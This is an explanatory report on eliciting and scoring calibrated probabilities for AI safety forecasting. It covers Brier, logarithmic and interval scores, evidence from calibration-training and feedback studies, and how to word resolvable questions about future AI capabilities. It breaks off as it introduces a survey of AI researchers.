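# Eliciting calibrated probabilities and communicating uncertainty in AI safety forecasting

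## What a calibrated probability is and how it is scored

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) to an event whose outcome nobody yet knows. Weather services issue such forecasts every day and can check them the next. People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) can rarely do this. They need probabilities for events with little or no track record, such as an AI model becoming able to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, so the numbers come largely from judgment. Elicitation means using a structured method to draw a probability or a range from a person's judgment. Most of the tools for eliciting probabilities and checking the results come from meteorology and psychology, and predate these questions about AI by decades.

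### Why safety decisions need such numbers

Safety engineers usually describe a risk by the likelihood and severity of a harm. Developers of the most capable AI models mostly use capability as a proxy for risk instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). They set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for new safeguards or decisions. Someone still has to judge how soon a model will cross a threshold, because safeguards take time to build, and how likely harm becomes once it has. A developer that sees a 60% chance of crossing within a year has reason to start on the safeguards now, while one that sees a 2% chance might spend the money elsewhere.

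The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to meet their duties under the AI Act. The chairs of its chapter on the most advanced models explain the chapter's purpose in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that in April 2026 the European Commission and the Code's signatories discussed having providers use structured forecasting to estimate when their future systems may exceed the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached.

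People disagree about how much to rely on numerical estimates. For cyberattacks, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for thresholds based on measurable probabilities and connected to harms, but adds that a number is useful only if a policy decision depends on it. The *gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is more cautious. It recommends quantitative estimates where modelling is possible and warns that for some risks the error bars are unacceptably large. That is a fair worry, but a developer that releases a model without extra safeguards is acting as if the probability of harm were low, even if it never gives a number.

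### A probability for something that happens once

Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to the claim "a model passes this threshold by the end of 2028". One old view treats a probability as a frequency, the proportion of trials in which the event occurs, but this makes the 30% hard to interpret because 2028 will end only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this the problem of the single case and gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, where the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair the coin. The forecaster could count outcomes in a class of similar past events, but it is rarely clear which class to use. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for analysts who must forecast the course of a civil war and can compare it only with a few rather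 different wars.

Most forecasters, at least implicitly, treat a probability as a measure of a person's degree of belief. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it by a price. Believing the claim about 2028 to degree 0.3 means regarding 30 cents as the fair price, for buyer and seller alike, of a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim comes true. This definition applies even to events that can happen only once. However, a person may refuse to bet, or may have a higher price for selling than for buying if the belief is vague. Bets on catastrophe are also hard to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in the UK who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to ask which price a person regards as fair, without any bet taking place.

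A second distinction concerns the source of the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as opposed to chance variation in a process that people understand. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin that someone has flipped and covered with a hand. The coin has already landed, so no chance remains, but 50% is still the right probability for anyone who has not looked. Whether an existing AI model could pass a threshold with better prompting is a similar question, because the answer is already a fact that testing might reveal. Much of the uncertainty about AI thresholds is probably epistemic, so research may be able to reduce it. A probability alone does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. A forecaster may say 50% about a fair coin and 50% about a technology they barely understand, but only the second figure should change much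 when the next test result comes in.

### Calibration and discrimination

A person's fair prices, in de Finetti's sense, can be consistent with one another and still have nothing to do with the world. A single outcome can't reveal this, since a 30% forecast is compatible with the event happening or not happening, but a large set of forecasts can. A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and about 5% of those they give a 5% chance. The set can include different kinds of events that each happen only once, such as an election and a benchmark result.

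To measure calibration, researchers group forecasts by stated probability and compare each group's probability with the share of its events that happened. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (2021) did this for a crowd of forecasters and found an average squared gap of 0.0043 with groups one percentage point wide and 0.0015 with groups five points wide. The smaller figure corresponds to a typical gap of about four percentage points, which is very good. Both figures describe the same forecasts, so a calibration figure means little unless its author also states how wide the groups are.

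Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Many papers call it "resolution" and call calibration error "reliability". (Forecasters also say that a question resolves when the outcome settles it, under criteria that they fixed in advance. That is a different matter.)

A forecaster can have calibration or discrimination without the other. If seven of ten AI models pass a test, a forecaster who gave each model a 70% chance of passing is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and is no help to anyone who wants to know which models to worry about. A second forecaster, who said 80% for the seven that passed and 20% for the three that failed, has perfect discrimination but is imperfectly calibrated, because her 80% events always happened and her 20% events never did. Yet she gave every true claim a higher probability than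 the first forecaster did, and every false claim a lower one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* credits the philosopher James M. Joyce with this objection to calibration as a measure of good belief. The objection seems decisive against using calibration alone.

Experiments also show that people can become better calibrated without getting much better at telling cases apart. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. One group practised with cautious probabilities from an AI model, and its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. It improved little or no more than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from the rest. Most of the change was a reduction in over-extremity, the common habit of giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than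 one's knowledge warrants.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, combines both qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Some tournaments add the squared differences for "happens" and "does not happen", which gives a scale from 0 to 2, so those scores need to be halved before they are compared with scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

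On the ten questions, the forecaster who said 70% every time scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 on each of the seven events that happened and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 on each of the three that did not, an average of 0.21. A forecaster who said 90% every time scores 0.01 on seven questions and 0.81 on three, an average of 0.25. Saying 50% every time also scores 0.25, so the forecaster who said 90% did no better than that, despite leaning the right way on seven of the ten questions.

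The reason becomes visible when one splits the score into parts. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits the method to a 1973 paper by Murphy:

Brier score = base uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Let *b* be the share of all the events that happened. Sort the questions into groups by stated probability. For each group, let *w* be its share of the questions, *f* the stated probability and *o* the share of its events that happened. In the form that *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives, the parts are then:

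- base uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*)
- discrimination = the sum over groups of *w*(*o* − *b*)²
- calibration error = the sum over groups of *w*(*f* − *o*)²

Base uncertainty depends only on the events, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who gives every event the same probability has zero discrimination, because all the events fall into one group and the share that happened in that group is the overall share. The forecaster who said 90% has a calibration error of (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, which is the whole difference between their score of 0.25 and the base uncertainty of 0.21.

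| Forecasts on the ten questions | Base uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% every time | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 50% every time | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% for the seven that happened, 20% for the other three | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The second and fourth rows have the same calibration error but differ greatly in usefulness. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) describes a real case in which calibration error alone was misleading. A published method for adjusting the probabilities of image-recognition models cut calibration error to a seventh of its original value on a standard set of images in ten categories, but the Brier score more than doubled and the share of misclassified images rose from about 5% to 11%.

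A Brier score depends partly on the base uncertainty of the questions. If only 2% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 2% every time scores about 0.02, which looks excellent but takes no skill beyond knowing the base rate. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable.

Ten questions are also very few. Even if ten independent events each had exactly the 90% chance a forecaster gave them, seven or fewer would happen about 7% of the time. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 trials or more. Hardly any forecaster has answered 100 questions about dangerous AI capabilities whose outcomes are now known, so their record has to come mostly from other subjects. Relying on that record assumes that calibration carries over from those subjects.

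### The logarithmic score, and why honesty pays

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Under an improper rule, a forecaster who knows the rule may be tempted to misreport. Suppose the score were the unsquared distance between probability and outcome, with lower scores being better. Someone who believes 70% would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting 70% but 0.30 from reporting 100%, so they would do best to exaggerate. Counting wrong calls is not much better, because forecasts of 51% and 99% then earn the same score. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists the Brier and logarithmic scores as strictly proper and the count of wrong calls as proper but not strictly so.

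The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it has no upper limit. To see that both scores are strictly proper, let a forecaster believe *q* and report *r*. The expected scores are:

- Brier: *q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)², which is smallest at *r* = *q*.
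- Logarithmic: −*q* ln *r* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*), whose slope (*r* − *q*)/(*r*(1 − *r*)) is negative below *q* and positive above it, so the minimum is again at *r* = *q*.

The first line also shows that the penalty for a wrong report is (*r* − *q*)², which is 0.04 when *q* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.9. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) uses this term to show that the Brier score is strictly proper.

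Both rules reward honesty, but they do not always rank forecasters alike. In the table, saying 90% ties with saying 50% on the Brier score and loses to it on the logarithmic score. The rules differ more for rare events. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who had given it 1% and one who had given it 0.01% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. This favours the logarithmic score for AI risks, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand may decide what a developer does. Its drawback is that one bad miss can outweigh a long record, and a forecaster who said 0% about something that happened gets an infinite penalty. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, report that the organisers of a US influenza forecasting challenge capped the penalty at 10 to avoid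 this, and that the capped score was no longer proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, mention that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. They also point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the rule should be chosen for the decision at hand.

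### Scoring a range

Many AI forecasts concern a quantity, such as the best score that any AI model will have reached on some dangerous-capability test by the end of 2028. The natural answer is a credible interval, a range that the forecaster believes contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 80%. A first check is how often the ranges contain the true value, but a forecaster giving 80% intervals could pass it by making eight out of ten absurdly wide and the other two absurdly narrow.

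The interval score closes this loophole. For an 80% range, it equals the width of the range, plus ten times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the range if the value falls outside it. Lower scores are again better. If the forecaster's range runs from 40 to 60 points and the true value is 55, the score is 20. If the true value is 65, the score is 20 + 10 × 5 = 70, the same as for a wider range from 20 to 90. *FinBench* (2026), a test of AI models as financial forecasters, uses the terms "cowardice" for ranges that are too wide and "recklessness" for ranges that are too narrow, the two faults that the score penalises.

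The multiplier of ten gives forecasters the lowest expected penalty when they report their honest 80% range. Moving the upper end of the range out by one point adds one point to the penalty for the extra width, but removes ten points if the true value lies beyond the new end. The move lowers the expected penalty as long as the forecaster believes the true value has more than a 10% chance of lying beyond that end. The same applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves 10% on each side. For other levels, the multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the range, so a 90% range has a multiplier of 20.

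Bracher and colleagues applied the score to two statistical models that predicted influenza in the United States one week ahead. The 80% ranges of one model contained 88% of the outcomes, and those of the other contained all of them, so the first model's coverage was closer to 80%. But the second model scored better, because the two models' ranges were about equally wide and the first was penalized more for outcomes that fell outside its ranges.

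### Who makes the forecasts

The forecasters differ widely in what they have practised. Superforecasters have top accuracy records from past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Mellers and colleagues gave the name to the most accurate 2% each year in the US intelligence community's tournaments of 2011 to 2015. Subject experts, such as virologists or security researchers, know their field but may never have had a probability checked, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) does not assume that they would beat large groups of practised non-experts. Evaluation teams at AI developers and independent institutes test models for dangerous abilities and judge how close the models are to a threshold. AI models now also make forecasts, but their record still needs checking against outcomes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*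 (2026) describes SaferAI's risk estimates, which combine expert panels with simulated experts run on language models. Such panels can use decades of incident data for cyberattacks, but they have no comparable database for biological attacks and must reason about events that have not occurred. The paper therefore considers calibration training especially important for estimating biological risks.

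## Training people to give calibrated probabilities

Most of the calibration courses that researchers have tested take between half an hour and four hours, and their contents overlap heavily. People who take them often improve modestly on questions like the ones they practised on. It is much less clear whether they also improve on the questions AI forecasters care about, which may concern events years away in a field that changes quickly.

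### What a course teaches

Suppose a new test of dangerous capabilities has just come out, and a trainee must estimate the probability that some AI model will score above 80% on it within a year. A course would first have her look for a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. If models passed that mark within a year on 8 of the last 20 tests of comparable difficulty, the base rate is 40%, and she starts there. People should debate which tests are comparable. Models may have taken longer to pass that mark on tests that involve laboratory work, and if that narrower class gives 15%, the gap is a sign that the 40% estimate was uncertain.

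Next she updates on evidence about this particular test. Suppose an early model scores 35% in the first month, and she judges that score three times as likely if models will beat the test within the year as if they won't. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by three. A probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, which become 6 to 3, or 67%. The factor of three is a judgment, though, and it is easy to count the same evidence twice.

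She then averages her figure with other estimates. If a trend line through earlier models' scores suggests 45% and a colleague says 50%, the mean of the three is 54%. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel, so it helps less if the colleague relied on the same early score.

The equivalent-bet test checks whether a forecaster believes the probability she has written down. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes the version that a commercial course teaches. Suppose a trainee has written down 54%. She imagines two games with the same $1,000 prize. In one she wins if the event happens, and in the other she spins a wheel that gives her a 54% chance of winning. If she would rather spin the wheel, her real probability is below 54% and she should lower her estimate. If she would rather bet on the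 event, she should raise it. She repeats this until she has no preference between the games. The test is a more approachable form of de Finetti's fair price because she doesn't have to name a price.

For a 90% range, the trainee compares a bet on each end separately with a spin of a wheel that has a 95% chance of winning. The course warns that most people prefer the wheel to their first ranges and then widen them too little, so it teaches them to start with a range that is far too wide and then narrow it. It also teaches the premortem, in which trainees assume their answer is wrong, explain why, and adjust it. The betting test suits questions about test scores better than questions about catastrophes, since $1,000 is worth little to someone who can collect it only after the catastrophe.

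The rest of a course is practice with feedback. Trainees answer many questions whose answers they can soon check, often trivia, and then look at their calibration curve, which plots the probabilities they stated against the share of events that happened. Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) argues that a check on someone's judgment should be as simple as an optician's chart. A calibration curve is nearly that simple, but it takes many answers to be reliable. If a trainee has said 80% twenty times and 13 of those events happened, her curve shows 65% where it should show 80%, but a calibrated person would do that badly or worse about 9% of the time. If 65 out of 100 events happened, the chance of a calibrated person doing that badly or worse would be less than one in a thousand, and she should start saying something nearer 65% when she feels 80% sure.

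### The Good Judgment Project's experiment

The best evidence that a short course improves real forecasts comes from the US intelligence community's tournaments of 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, one of five competing university-based teams, randomly assigned its volunteers to a trained or an untrained group. The training took at most an hour. Each season offered 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and the volunteers chose which to answer. The researchers compared each person's Brier score with the average score on the same question to allow for differences in difficulty.

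| Season and type of training | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability training | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario training | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2012–13, combined course | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14, with political science added | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15, same content, slightly revised | 131 | 102 | 7% |

Probability training covered the steps above, while scenario training had people question their assumptions and work out best and worst cases. The training effect was statistically significant in every season, but returning volunteers stayed in their original group, so the seasons are not independent repetitions. The figures also cover only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a season, and about two thirds of the volunteers had some graduate education. These participants might well resemble an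 AI evaluation team, but they do not resemble a random sample of the public.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives raw scores for the first two seasons, which make a 10% improvement easier to judge. Halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale, the first-season scores of untrained people working alone were 0.22 for forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.155 for those made in its last week. People with probability training scored 0.20 and 0.145. Waiting for news therefore improved the score about three times as much as training did. In the second season, superforecasters working in teams scored 0.125 and 0.035, while untrained people working alone scored 0.23 and 0.13. Choosing people with proven records seems to improve scores far more than an hour of training, but finding them takes a season of resolved questions.

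In the last season, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the course's ten principles they had used, and the researchers collected 6,714 of their explanations. Forecasts marked with comparison classes (the course's name for reference classes) had better scores. Those marked with post-mortems had worse scores, probably because people conduct post-mortems after getting a forecast wrong. Forecasts marked with other political perspectives also did worse. As a group, the principles about probability correlated with accuracy and the ones about politics did not. These results are only correlational because the forecasters chose their own methods, and the project never taught reference classes alone to one group and something else to another. Reference classes are still the obvious choice for a team that has time to teach only one thing.

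Volunteers who came back for another season were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Volunteers who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, although frequent updating also lets a forecaster take late news into account. Mellers and colleagues tested whether training worked only by encouraging people to forecast earlier and more often, and found that it still had an effect after they controlled for both.

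This was training in accuracy more than in calibration. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that the tournament's forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%, and that training and teamwork together cut this to 1%. Because there was little overconfidence to remove, much of the gain in Brier score probably came from better discrimination. Mellers and colleagues found that training also improved discrimination.

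### What feedback does

The two main kinds of feedback are outcome feedback, which gives people the right answer, and performance feedback, which shows them how their probabilities have compared with the outcomes. For example, performance feedback might show that they were right on 70% of the questions where they claimed 90% confidence. It should help more than outcome feedback, because people who see only the right answers have to keep a running tally in their heads to learn anything about their calibration.

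In the classic experiment, *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received comprehensive feedback after each session. They improved a good deal, but almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions found the same pattern. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared outcome feedback with three kinds of performance feedback over four sessions of 55 forecasts each. Calibration feedback brought large gains, again in a single step, between the second and third sessions. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence. If most of the benefit comes in one step, repeating the same drill over many sessions is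 a poor use of an expert's time.

Later attempts to automate the process have had smaller effects. *Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone, Luu and colleagues, 2023) tested individual feedback generated by a computer. Trainees became less confident than an untrained control group, but their overall calibration was better only in the second of two experiments, which used a modified form of blackjack instead of the baseball games used in the first. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the app's harder training was associated with modestly better calibration and Brier scores. The comparison relied on statistical matching of similar students, and the researchers call the result a proof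 of concept.

The largest of these studies, *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025), ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who had to pick the more populous of two cities and state their confidence. One group got no feedback. A second saw whether each answer was right. A third also saw a score for each answer, from a variant of the logarithmic score meant to be easier to understand, and learned after each block of questions whether they had been over- or underconfident overall. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. This is evidence against training with scoring rules and, to some extent, against personal calibration feedback, since the third group received both. A one-line verdict after each block may be too little feedback, and people may need to see their whole calibration curve and discuss it with someone,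 though this is a guess.

Outcome feedback sometimes helps. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays with one of two kinds of feedback or none, and then another 10 without feedback. Confidence accounted for 5% of the variation in accuracy in the control group, 12% among interns who had learned whether they were right, and 19% among those who had also learned why. However, this measure is closer to discrimination than to calibration, and the interns had also become better at reading X-rays. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, which used harder cases, giving residents the correct diagnosis did not help and made them less confident in the diagnoses they had got right.

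That last result raises a more serious worry, which Kelly and Mandel's study illustrates. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after the commercial course, which takes three to four hours and includes the equivalent-bet test and six calibration tests with feedback. The analysts' average overconfidence across two tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but this average combines two opposite errors. The analysts were initially overconfident when giving 90% ranges for city populations, and the course helped a lot. They were initially underconfident when judging true-or-false statements about the same subject, and the course made this worse. How much a person changed on one task was unrelated to how much they changed on the other.

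The study had no control group, so practice may explain part of the change. Still, the simplest interpretation is that the course taught analysts to be less confident about everything, which helps overconfident people but harms others. Before buying a course, a team should therefore check whether it is overconfident or underconfident, separately for ranges and for yes-or-no questions.

### Learning from an AI model's probabilities

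Trainees could also learn from the example of an AI model that attaches a probability to each of its judgments. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a November 2026 experiment with cell images, tested this with three groups of 100 novices. Everyone judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI model's verdict after each, and finally took a test without help.

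All three groups saw the output of the same neural network, which was right about 94% of the time. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. The second saw probabilities that the researchers had corrected to match the model's accuracy, which put more than four fifths of them below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only a verdict of cancerous or not. Only the group that saw the original, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated.

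The researchers described the change with a formula that is useful for anyone's calibration curve. Let *x* be the stated probability and *p* the frequency with which such events really happen. Then:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) + *β*

For a calibrated person, *α* is 1 and *β* is 0. An *α* below 1 means that the person's probabilities are too extreme, and a nonzero *β* means that they are too low or too high overall. In the first group, the average *α* rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so the novices became less overconfident but were still much too sure of themselves. If we ignore the small *β*, a stated 90% corresponded to a real frequency of about 65% before the practice and about 77% after it.

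They had picked up a general level of caution, as the analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study seem to have done, rather than learning which cells were hard to judge. This matters for any organisation planning to have staff practise alongside an AI forecaster. A knowledgeable, well-calibrated model will often give probabilities such as 3% or 98%, and a novice who copies that confidence without knowing as much will do badly. In a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, which the paper cites, people's confidence drifted towards that of the AI model they worked with, and the calibration of the overconfident majority got worse. A trainer could tone down the model's probabilities for overconfident beginners, and the paper recommends that anyone who does this disclose it. Underconfident trainees would presumably need the opposite, but the experiment did not test this. It also covered only one visual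 task in one session, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

### What AI forecasters use for practice

Much of the documented training among people who work on AI risk consists of free online games. Open Philanthropy, a funder whose grants include work on AI safety, commissioned an app called Calibrate Your Judgment for its own staff and the public. Muir (2019) describes the app as practice in putting numbers on uncertain judgments. *New web app for calibration training* (Muehlhauser, 2018) announced it, and according to a later note on that post, Open Philanthropy stopped actively maintaining it in June 2024. The website *Quantified Intuitions* has a game in which players give ranges as answers to trivia questions related to effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety.

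The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, keeps a list of calibration exercises and marks seven of them as dead or unmaintained, including the tutorials of the forecasting site Metaculus. It is hard to find public accounts of AI evaluation teams that train their staff and track each person's calibration, although some experts in cyber risk modelling do calibration exercises before they give estimates. A team that wants a durable system would probably do better to keep a spreadsheet of its own forecasts than to rely on an exercise that someone else maintains.

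### Whether the skill carries over to AI

None of these experiments tested whether training on trivia or geopolitics helps people give better dates for AI capabilities. The optimistic argument is that most people are badly overconfident about most things, so a course that makes them less confident should help almost everywhere. Consistent with this, users of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' app trained on generic questions and improved on football questions. Douglas Hubbard, whose company sells the course that the Canadian analysts took, trained 16 technology analysts in 1997. He then had them judge 20 predictions about the computer industry over the next five months. By his account, they were close to perfectly calibrated, while 16 untrained executives from client companies were very overconfident. This is the closest to a test on technology forecasts, but Hubbard did not assign people to the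 groups at random, and professional analysts might have done better than their clients even without training.

The less encouraging evidence comes from better-documented studies. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. Kelly and Mandel found no link between improvement on two tasks even though both were about city populations, and forecasting AI timelines differs from trivia much more than those tasks differ from each other. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a correction learned at one level of difficulty may be wrong at another.

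Another problem is that the evidence for training is weakest for the forecasts made furthest ahead, and even those were made months rather than years ahead. The Good Judgment Project's questions in the first two seasons stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. In the first season, training improved forecasts from the first week of a question to the last. In the second, its benefit was statistically clear only in the middle of the period a question was open, and in the first week, trained forecasters working in teams scored slightly worse than untrained forecasters working in teams.

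The outcomes of AI questions also tend to be correlated. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who get no feedback on outcomes should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten capabilities a 70% chance of arriving by 2030, because she thinks there is a 70% chance of fast progress, which would bring all ten, and a 30% chance of slow progress, which would bring none. Her probabilities are sensible, but she will look too cautious if all ten arrive and very overconfident if none do. Real cases are less extreme, but shared causes still make any one person's calibration curve on AI questions hard to interpret. Kadane and Lichtenstein even suggested that efforts to train people for calibration may be misplaced. That conclusion is too strong for people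 whose 90% ranges on ordinary facts miss half the time, because a few hours of practice can reveal their overconfidence.

Trivia games are also limited because they mostly teach people how wide to make their ranges, which is the *α* in the formula above. A forecaster who expects every AI capability three years too late has a different fault, closer to *β*, which practice on city populations won't reveal. Wider ranges would include more of the outcomes, but the middle of each range would still be three years late.

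Having forecasters practise on questions from their own field seems the most promising remedy. Royal Dutch Shell is said to have done this with geologists who gave a 40% chance to sites where fewer than 20% of wells found oil. They worked through old cases from the company's files, gave probabilities and ranges, and then learned what the drilling had found. Afterwards, their 30% forecasts reportedly came true about three times in ten. The account has no control group, but the method would suit AI evaluators. They could write down a range for a model's score before each test run and learn the answer within days, and a team that runs fifty tests a year would soon have a usable calibration curve for each member. This would only give them practice at short-term forecasts, but it would at least expose a consistent tendency to predict too little or too much progress, which is the error most likely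 to spoil a forecast for 2030.

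## Wording a question about a future AI capability

An evaluator who predicts a range for a test result soon learns whether she was right, because the test determines the answer, but a forecast for 2030 usually has no such test. If one forecaster gives 60% to "AI can do a researcher's job by 2030" and another gives 20%, they may disagree about AI, or they may just be picturing different jobs. At the end of 2030, they could look at the same AI models and still argue about who was right.

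### From a vague threshold to a question that can resolve

The question must specify which AI system counts, what it must do, how often it must succeed, what evidence would show this, the deadline, and who decides the outcome. The table adds these details one at a time.

| Added | The question at this stage | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | When will AI be able to do a researcher's job? | Nearly every word |
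| System | When will a publicly available AI system, working without human help, be able to do an AI researcher's job? | Which parts of the job count |
| Task | When will such a system be able to complete projects that take an experienced AI researcher about a week? | Whether one success is enough, and at what cost |
| Success rate | When will it complete at least 32 of 40 such projects, with one attempt at each, for no more than the researcher's pay? | Whether the developer may pick the projects and grade the work |
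| Evidence | When will it do so in a published test by an outside organisation, on projects that were secret until then? | How long to wait for an answer |
| Date | Will it do so by 31 December 2028? | Who rules on borderline cases, and what happens if nobody runs a test |

With a judge added, the full question might read:

> Will a publicly available AI system, working without human help, complete at least 32 of 40 AI research projects in a test that ends by 31 December 2028? Each project must have taken an experienced researcher 30 to 50 hours and must have stayed secret until the test. The system gets one attempt at each and may cost no more than the researcher's pay. An organisation independent of the developer must run the test and publish the results by 31 March 2029. A panel of five AI researchers, named in advance, decides by majority whether a test meets these conditions. If nobody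 runs such a test, the question is void.

A developer applying its own safety policy would replace "publicly available" with "any model we have trained", since a model can cross a threshold well before its release.

The new question is narrower than the old one because a researcher also chooses what to study, so a system could pass this test and still be unable to do the job. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a template from the Forecasting Research Institute for weighing such losses. The writer drafts several versions of a question and compares how well each captures the original idea, how it might resolve "yes" or "no" misleadingly, how easily someone could settle it, and how much effort forecasters would need to answer it. Here, a "no" would be misleading if AI did most research but failed nine of the 40 projects because of some quirk in the grading.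 If that seems likely, adding a second question is usually better than adding another clause to the first.

The rule about missing tests also affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a good enough system will exist in time, but only a 50% chance that anyone will run the test, whether or not such a system exists. If a missing test counted as "no", she should answer 30%, and readers would probably take her for a sceptic about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. One LEAP question asks whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. It resolves "no" unless the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, reports a solution. That is easy to check, but a correct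 proof may exist long before Clay reports it, so panelists have to forecast how quickly Clay will act as well as how quickly AI will progress.

A benchmark can change after people have made their forecasts. LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, allows for this. If the benchmark's developer changes the original problems, the Forecasting Research Institute will try to have models tested on the April 2025 version, and it may adjust or reject a score if models saw the problems in training. A later question asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark whose problems change regularly, and the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems after the survey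 closed, but scores on later sets may be lower. Unless the question specifies which set counts, two judges could resolve it differently.

Background figures need the same care. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, it showed panelists a current figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the figure panelists saw but only about four times the newer one. It is hard to know what they would have forecast if they had seen 4.1%.

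### Asking for a year or for a probability

Even precise questions are open to framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by the wording or response format (such as percentages or odds) rather than the substance. Some of the best evidence on AI comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

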